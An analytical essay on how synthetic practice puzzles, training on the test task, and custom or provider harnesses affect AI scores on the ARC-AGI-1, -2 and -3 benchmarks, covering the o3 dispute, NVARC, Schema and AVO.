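A developer can prepare a system for ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks without seeing them or any scores on them. All ARC-AGI-2 puzzles share a format and a set of basic concepts, and they are made in the same way. They therefore form a task family, and anyone can make similar puzzles for practice.

### Making practice puzzles

There are too few public tasks to train a large network from scratch. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents a program for each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks. Each program can generate at least 10,000 different examples of its task's rule. For the 2 by 2 puzzle, such a program would pick a cell and a color at random, put the color in the cell, and fill the output with that color. A second program computes the correct output for every input,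 so faulty examples can be discarded.

Hodel varied whatever a rule leaves open. A generator for the 2 by 2 puzzle would often put the colored cell on the right, so its examples would not train a network to follow the left-column rule. But this collection, Re-ARC, contains only rules that were already public. Hodel considers generalizing across tasks, to different rules, much more relevant than generalizing within a task, to harder examples of the same rule.

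In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) also generated new rules, using a method called BARC. They started with 100 handwritten seeds, each based on a public training task. Each seed has an English description of the rule, a function that applies it, and a function that makes random inputs. A language model reads some of the descriptions and writes a new one that mixes or changes their ideas. It then writes the two functions for the new rule, using the seeds with the most similar descriptions as examples. Running those functions produces a puzzle with its answers. For example, a seed about filling a grid with its only color and another about framed areas might lead to a puzzle in which each frame fills with the color of the one cell inside it.

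Li and colleagues made 400,000 puzzles from 100 to 160 seeds. Their models' scores on the public evaluation tasks kept rising as the models trained on more synthetic puzzles, but writing more seeds soon stopped helping. They suspect that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that after enough seeds essentially all the important ones have appeared. If so, a developer can cover the concepts behind ARC-AGI-1 in advance, even though every hidden task combines them in its own way.

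The 2025 competition winner, NVARC, used 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which it expanded to 3.2 million by adding altered versions. NVIDIA, where both team members work, explains that heavy reasoning methods were too slow for Kaggle's time limit. The team therefore used larger models to do the complex reasoning beforehand, while making the puzzles. The small model that took the test only had to "recognize and adapt patterns." This is a legitimate way to win, but it makes the winning score of 24.03% weaker evidence that the small model could learn something new from little experience. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another collection of more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks.

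Training on more tasks doesn't always help, though. Nguyen and Trinh created 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks, and checked that no two rules behaved alike and that shortcuts such as copying the input would fail. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks. Further training on 1,920 records of real tasks raised its average to 31.72%, but when that training also included the whole synthetic collection, the model scored 28.61%.

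Identical runs of this model vary by about two points, so the synthetic tasks may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. They weren't very similar to real tasks. Their inputs were typically about twice as large, and the output was the same size as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. NVARC's model had already trained on millions of puzzles, so it may also have had little to gain from more.

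### The dispute over o3

The best-known argument about preparation concerns OpenAI's o3-preview. In December 2024, it scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize labeled o3 "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

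The LessWrong forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* objected that o3 had "trained on the test" instead of starting from scratch. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody would know how important the advance was until outside scientists had examined it.

ARC's rules allowed OpenAI to train o3 on the 300 tasks, so the charge of cheating is wrong. The tasks came from the public training set, which Chollet and colleagues describe as a way to demonstrate the format and let systems learn core knowledge. OpenAI staff said these tasks made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data. The training is a stronger objection to comparing o3's 75.7% with GPT-4o's 5%, because OpenAI isn't known to have prepared GPT-4o in the same way.

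Comparing public and semi-private scores, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't show whether practice on the task family helped a model, because such practice should raise both scores and needn't leave a gap between them. On the public evaluation tasks, o3-preview scored 82.8% and 91.5%, seven and four points above its semi-private scores. These gaps are small by ARC Prize's standards, but they don't rule out an effect from practice.

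OpenAI said it hadn't trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, about 20 to 35 points below the earlier o3. Training on the 300 tasks may not explain the whole gap, because the released o3 was a different model, with less computation available during the test, added image input, and fine-tuning for chat. It had also probably encountered some ARC tasks indirectly, because they are widely available online. Measuring the effect of the training would require testing the same model with and without the 300 tasks, and only OpenAI could provide that pair.

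### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish two practices that people confused in the o3 dispute. Training on the test data means including the test questions themselves in the training data, which everyone agrees is wrong. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what kind of test it will be, for example by adding thousands of multiple-choice questions to a model's training because an important benchmark is multiple choice. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

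Researchers tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Models from after November 2023 did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K.

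To check this explanation, they created such an advantage by giving extra practice to only some copies of the older models. This opened a similar gap, which they then closed by training both groups further.

| Groups compared | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
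| The same two groups after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaked questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers took two other benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote them as multiple-choice tests. One of them, ARC Challenge, is a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the rewritten tests. Since the questions were the same, the newer models must have been better at the format. Beger and colleagues' experiment is a similar check on ARC-AGI, since GPT-5.2 solved fewer of the same puzzles when symbols replaced the digits.

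Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to correct for differences in preparation by giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal for athletes.

This would be hard to apply to ARC-AGI's leaderboards, because outsiders can't freely retrain the leading commercial models. It would also change what the benchmark measures. If every model practiced on 100,000 puzzles first, the scores would show which model was best after a lot of practice, whereas Chollet wanted to know which one needs the least practice. The correction would still settle disputes, like the one over o3, about whether one model is better than another or just better prepared.

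How much preparation matters also depends on how far its benefits extend. *Soft contamination* reports an experiment in which Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, was trained on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy on the other half, which it hadn't seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On a related benchmark of detective puzzles, its accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. Familiarity with a task family would produce this pattern of a large gain on hidden problems of the same kind and almost none on the related benchmark.

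Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on rewritten logic-grid puzzles didn't help even with other puzzles from the same set, but training on rewritten programming problems raised accuracy on a separate programming benchmark from 55% to 67%. So it is hard to predict from these experiments how far practice on ARC puzzles would carry over.

### Knowledge overfitting

In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that AI models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in a new way, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell." Private tasks prevent a model from succeeding by memorizing answers, but a reasoning model can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from what it knows, as long as its training covers the general area. If the private tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a model trained on a lot of ARC material needs to adapt only a little.

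"Overfitting" here means fitting a model too closely to one task family. It raises the score on hidden tasks from that family, whereas ordinary overfitting leads to a poor score, so it shows up only when the model is tested on a different family.

The evidence was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code unprompted. This shows the model knew the task family well, but not that its knowledge helped it solve the task. ARC Prize believes the knowledge helps, but says it doesn't know how much.

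Some developers openly train models on ARC-style tasks. NVIDIA's dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* is for reinforcement learning in which a model practices writing Python programs that solve ARC puzzles. It includes public training tasks and versions of them with enlarged grids or changed colors. Its rows are labeled "ultra_v3," apparently the NVIDIA model that trained on them. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how common such training is.

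### When a new version comes out

Hidden tasks from the same family can't reveal this kind of preparation, so a new version of the benchmark is a natural experiment. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, when AI systems had been improving quickly on ARC-AGI-1.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42% | 2.3% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 32% | 2% |
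| Tiny Recursive Model (public tasks) | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CompressARC (public tasks) | 20% | 4% |

These systems' scores could have fallen because the systems had mainly learned patterns specific to ARC-AGI-1, or because the new tasks are harder. CompressARC's result suggests that difficulty explains much of the drop. Its designers knew the old tasks, but the program itself trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and it still lost four-fifths of its score.

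Human results are harder to interpret. People succeeded at about the same rate on both versions, 64% and 62%, but the two studies counted success differently, and people took several times as long on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 also excludes tasks that brute-force search could solve, which by design made it harder for some existing programs.

In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 in every type of system. They attribute the drop to a shared weakness in combining rules, but acknowledge that they can't tell how much of larger models' higher scores comes from better reasoning rather than contamination and tuning. The size of the drop also varies between models. The released o3's score fell by a factor of 18, while the best models now do almost as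 well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1.

Scores fell just as sharply from the second version to the third. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This drop is even harder to interpret because so much changed at once.

| | From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 | From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New rules | New rules and new goals to discover |
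| Difficulty | More rules combined in one task | Exploring, planning and remembering over many moves |
| Format | Unchanged | Games instead of solved examples |
| Scoring | Unchanged | Number of actions compared with people, then squared |

The change in scoring alone can make a large difference. An agent that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people would score (1/3.6)², or about 7.7%. This example doesn't explain GPT-5.6's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-5.6 didn't finish every level, but it shows that the score isn't the percentage of games won. The software around the model also matters, and OpenAI reports that changing two settings tripled its scores.

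Comparing models with one another avoids some of these problems, because they all faced the same change. These results come from ARC Prize:

| Model, with the month of its result in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
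| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, are nearly tied on both grid benchmarks, but one scores 72.4% on the games and the other 2.6%. If all three benchmarks measured one general ability, the game scores should be much closer. So at least one of these scores must depend heavily on something narrower, which could be practice with grid puzzles, practice with games, or a skill that only the games require, such as keeping track of a long series of moves.

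### General ability or familiarity

GPT-6.2's scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 were the highest verified in November 2026. Ten entries from three companies on ARC Prize's list have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

One reading is that these models have become good at working out unfamiliar rules. The scored tasks are unpublished and each has its own rule, so practice with the format doesn't supply the answer to a particular puzzle. The models have also improved on ARC-AGI-3, where knowing thousands of grid puzzles should help little.

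The other reading is that developers have trained their models on so much similar material that few hidden tasks are still unfamiliar. The Decoder took this view in late 2025, writing that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic and that the benchmark was turning into a marketing metric. On this reading, the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 prove less than they seem to, because a model can become familiar with two task families as well as one, and developers had had almost eight months with the public games of ARC-AGI-3 when GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

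The two readings are compatible. When o3-preview's results came out, Chollet argued that adapting to a new task takes both reusable knowledge and the ability to recombine it for that task. Practice on synthetic puzzles adds to that knowledge. A model trained on ten thousand rules about frames and colors still has to find the combination that fits three demonstration pairs. It has less to work out than a model trained on none, although the scores don't measure how much less.

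Scores from the first days of a new version are better evidence, because developers have had little time to prepare for it. The leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, so whatever they had learned from grid puzzles didn't transfer to its games, at least with the software ARC Prize used. ARC-AGI-4 will allow the same comparison for the current models if it differs as much from earlier versions.

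Developers can fairly reply that practicing on the task family isn't cheating, because the public training set is meant for it. This is a good defense of o3's 300 tasks but a weaker one of 103,000 synthetic puzzles, let alone 2.3 million, since nobody needs that many to learn the format and a few ideas that small children already have. The people who tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks had no special training. However, ARC Prize couldn't enforce a limit on practice for commercial models, because it can't inspect their training data.

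CompressARC, a small model trained from scratch without this preparation, scored 4% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVARC, which used a pretrained language model and millions of practice puzzles, scored 24.03% on the private ones. NVARC is clearly the better solver, but CompressARC could conceivably rank higher by Chollet's formula.

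## Software around the model in ARC-AGI-3

People can prepare a model before a test, and they can also give it better software to use during the test. In ARC-AGI-3, this software, called the harness, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. The score is meant to measure how well a system learns a game by playing it, but some of that learning may come from a harness that keeps records or suggests how to explore. The score alone doesn't show how much of the adaptation came from the model and how much from the people who designed its harness.

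### The rule at launch

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it kept custom harnesses off the official leaderboard and gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the rule is meant to prevent two kinds of overfitting. A designer who has seen the public games can fit a harness to them. A designer can also prepare a system for this type of game in general, by training it on many similar games or by writing useful strategies into its harness. Either way, the score would partly measure the designer's intelligence. The people who set the human baseline had no strategy advice or external tools, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI shouldn't need task-specific help either.

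ARC Prize lists harness results on a separate page, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games. Two entries come from the foundation itself. Its "Human Intelligence Harness," which contains as much human know-how as possible, scored 95.3%. OpenClaw, an existing harness that the foundation adapted to the games, scored 5.2% even though the foundation had equipped it with memory and code execution.

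The foundation expects the best general ideas from harness research to end up inside commercial models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. It began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

### The Duke experiment

The rule also drew on an early experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The results varied widely between games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

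The foundation concluded that a hand-built harness can help enormously on games its designers know, but that the improvement doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reported the same conclusion, with TR87 as the known game. But TR87 isn't among the three games named in the paper. The Duke team may have seen some version of it. If not, the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which is a weaker objection to harnesses than if the improvement never carried over.

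A community leaderboard entry from Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke suggests the same thing. Their agent, which searches its game logs and analyzes them with Python scripts, scored 50.2% on the 25 public games. If this is the harness from the experiment, most of its score came from games it wasn't built around, since perfect scores on the three it was built around would contribute only 12 points. The leaderboard doesn't show whether it is the same harness or which model it used.

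### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI challenged the rule's premise that the bare interface was neutral. GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 replays and reasoning traces. That analysis led OpenAI to study how the newer GPT-5.6 Sol played, and OpenAI found two problems with the official harness.

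The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames. Some levels take people around 50 moves, and a single move can produce several frames of animation. The harness could therefore drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

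OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available on later moves. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. With both on, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't report how much each setting contributed. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, about 10 percentage points above GPT-5.6.

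The result soon appeared in a misleading comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 itself had scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize first defended its uniform setup as the fair way to compare models. Chollet then accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3, but still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder interpreted this distinction as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet said that different companies' settings create "a potential parity issue," but that this was acceptable if the settings and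 costs were clearly reported.

### The two official harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which it describes in its testing policy as answering "different evaluation questions." The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

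Suppose a model infers on move 10 that stepping on a switch opens a distant door. In the Standard harness, that inference is available on move 11 only if the model wrote it down. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from move 10 available, and a good summary will still include the switch after the original frames are gone.

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses in September 2026:

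| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves and so fewer requests. Going from medium to maximum effort also raised the score in the Standard harness by 24 points, but hardly changed the Provider Adapter scores. Each score comes from one run, so the 99.9% at high effort probably isn't a real advantage over the 98.6% at maximum.

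Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none." This is odd because a model with reasoning turned off should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may have mattered more in that run. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

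Constantin also objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. This is still an eightfold increase in two months, so the article's title goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model.

Later models show the same split:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
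|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |

The Standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results list Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but this must be the Provider Adapter score, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%. The same results list another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.1%, which must also be an adapter score if 81.2% is the highest Standard score.

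The four models in the table score within 2.5 points of one another with adapters, but they are spread over 31 points in the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 moves from third place to first. The Standard harness may partly measure how well a model takes notes for itself. A model trained to think privately and reply briefly would be at a disadvantage there, even if it understood the games just as well.

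### AVO's 100% and Opus 5's 30%

Custom harnesses have produced even larger differences, the largest with AVO, the coding agent that NVIDIA first used to search for faster GPU kernels. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. NVIDIA described this as raising Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%," but warned in the same announcement against treating the two figures as a direct measurement of what AVO contributed.

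The warning is right, because much more than the harness changed:

| | The 30% result | The 100% result |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 55 semi-private games | 25 public games |
| Harness | ARC Prize's minimal interface, without tools | AVO, with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls |
| What the harness designers could study | The harness was the same for all models | All 25 games, and the designs of earlier harnesses that had played them |
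| Reasoning effort | High | A different setting |
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize | NVIDIA |

Opus 5's training data also extends past the launch of ARC-AGI-3, so the model itself may have seen material about the public games.

The designers' choices are the hardest of these differences to measure. NVIDIA considered two approaches that had already done well on the same 25 games. Tycho, which scores 100% on the community leaderboard, can build a program that models the game, while VISTA lets the model play more directly. NVIDIA chose VISTA's approach and wrote its own version of the interface. This made sense because NVIDIA wanted to test AVO as a general agent, but it started from a design that other people had already selected for success on these games.

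A fairer comparison is between AVO and VISTA, because both used Opus 5 on the public games. Both completed all 183 levels, but AVO needed about 12% fewer moves than VISTA's 7,542. That suggests AVO's architecture makes a modest difference once a model has any good harness. The agents still differed in several ways, including their input. VISTA's main version used images, while AVO gave the model every frame as a 64 by 64 grid of text. AVO's perfect score therefore counts against Banwait's view that such grids are the main obstacle, at least for a model as strong as Opus 5.

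### What an explicit model of the game contributes

Schema, the agent software that scored 99.2% on the public games with Claude Fable 5, has the most detailed evidence on how a harness helps. It gets the language model to write a program that predicts what each move will do. The process has four parts:

1. The model writes down its current theory of the game as code.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports each wrong prediction.
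3. The model searches for a plan by trying moves inside the program, which costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

In one level of LS20, for example, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but it turns blue. The harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model has to revise its theory to account for the color change.

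Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the ordinary coding agents made by the models' developers. Combined with OpenAI's figures, their results give four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games:

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, which can also keep notes in files and run code | 62.3% |
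| Schema | 96.7% |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Nearly three-fifths of the total improvement came from using Codex, a general product that was not designed for unfamiliar games. Schema added another 34 points.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most moves, with a limit of 2,000 moves per game.

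| Version of Schema | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.9% | |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% | 14.1 points |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% | 10.6 points |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% | 13.7 points |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% | 20.5 points |

Writing the theory as code therefore raised the score on these games by about 14 points. In one level of CN04, the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors while one of the pieces grows. The prose agent kept going back over the connection rules and took 1,219 moves. The agent with a program could list the possible arrangements and finished in 279.

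Even with a correct program, an agent can waste moves if it lacks planning. On one level of LS20, the version without planning had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves made so far, but the model had to work out its route itself and took 233 moves, while full Schema took 65. A program can also get worse as it is revised. In AR25, the agent without the check against past moves revised its program to fit the current level, and the share of its whole history that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

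The largest loss came from letting plans continue after a wrong prediction. In another LS20 level, the agent assumed it could use refueling stations more than once. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that this was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's moves came after a prediction had failed. This version scored lower than the one with only a prose theory, so an explicit model can hurt performance if the agent trusts it too much.

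These figures come from one model on ten games. The parts also depend on one another, so the losses overlap and shouldn't be added together. For example, a theory written in prose can't be run to try out plans. For these reasons, the 14-point figure doesn't show that the same part would, on its own, add 14 points to any agent.

The best models may now do some of this without Schema. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for planning and tracking the game state.

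### Human insight or missing memory

The case against custom harnesses is that a good one contains part of the solution. Schema's designers supplied the idea that an ARC-AGI-3 game is a small world of fixed rules that a program can reproduce, along with standard search methods for finding a path through it. Opus 4.8 still had to discover each game's rules, but not that writing a simulator was a good way to play. If the aim is to find out how a system approaches a new kind of problem, the choice to write a simulator is part of what the test should measure.

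The case against the bare interface is that it removes the model's private thoughts between moves, which any deployed agent would keep. OpenAI trains its models to keep these thoughts in the conversation, and its products work that way, so the bare interface tests the model under conditions that few customers would choose. It also makes the comparison with people less equal, because a person who realizes on move 10 that a switch opens a door still knows it on move 11 without having to write it down. ARC Prize's policy is to aim for the same testing procedure for people and machines, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that on this point.

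Retained reasoning contains nothing about switches or doors until the model discovers them, so the objection about human insight is weak here. The Provider Adapter's drawback is that each company designs its own context management, so the scores compare combinations of model and software. This makes them more useful to customers, who buy the combination, than to people who want to know which model learns better.

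Some harnesses fall in between, because the model builds much of the software itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that writes its own memories and reusable skills, creates helper agents and revises its own prompt as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, it started without hand-crafted tools. Its designers decided that self-revision was worthwhile, but the agent has to work out what to write. It scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, far below Schema, though the two may have used different models.

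### The same harness on unseen games

Someone could distinguish between these explanations by freezing a harness and running the same model with and without it on games that the harness's designers have never seen. The harness's advantage should disappear if it mainly contains knowledge of the public games, but remain if it supplies memory that the model lacked.

The closest thing to this test is ARC Prize's own comparison, which ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same hidden games. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is strong evidence that better context management helps on unfamiliar games. OpenAI had known since July that these settings suited ARC-AGI-3, but they weren't made for it and contain no strategies for playing.

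The evidence for custom harnesses is much more limited. Schema's and AVO's scores are all from public games. Schema's first results, from July, also involved some selection. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Opus 4.8 played each game first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score. Schema later scored 99.2% with Fable 5 alone, so this selection doesn't explain its success, but we still don't know how it would do on hidden games.

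Banwait's agent did far worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, using the same open model for both. This looks like the failure to transfer that the foundation warned about, but the two scores are calculated differently and the hidden games may be harder. A nine-hour limit also allows about 22 minutes per game when there are 25 games, but only about 10 when there are 55.

Banwait also tried a harness called Prime Agent, whose developers report 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Adapted to Kaggle, it scored between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden games. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without completing one. The model changed along with the games, because Kaggle's limits rule out anything like Opus 5, so the drop can't be attributed to the harness alone.

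The Kaggle competition shows that some custom harnesses work on games their designers haven't seen. The June leader, from Tufa Labs, wrote and ran Python in a live session, which ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. It scored only 1.21. By December, Tufa Labs had won the competition, and its winning entry and Frieder's system had both scored above 70% on hidden games. But entrants could improve their models as well as their harnesses, so the scores don't show how the same models would have done in the Standard harness.

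A frozen harness might succeed on hidden games only because its developers prepared it for this type of game. The hidden games share their format with the public ones, and a strategy such as writing a simulator could suit nearly all of them. Detecting this would require testing the harness on something other than this type of game.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Schema on DiG-bench, a collection of text-based games with hidden rules that appeared in August 2026, a month after Schema's first results. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. Schema's approach therefore isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3's colored grids, though the researchers could have adjusted it to these games, which were also public. The smaller gap at maximum effort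 suggests that more reasoning can make up for much of what a basic harness lacks.
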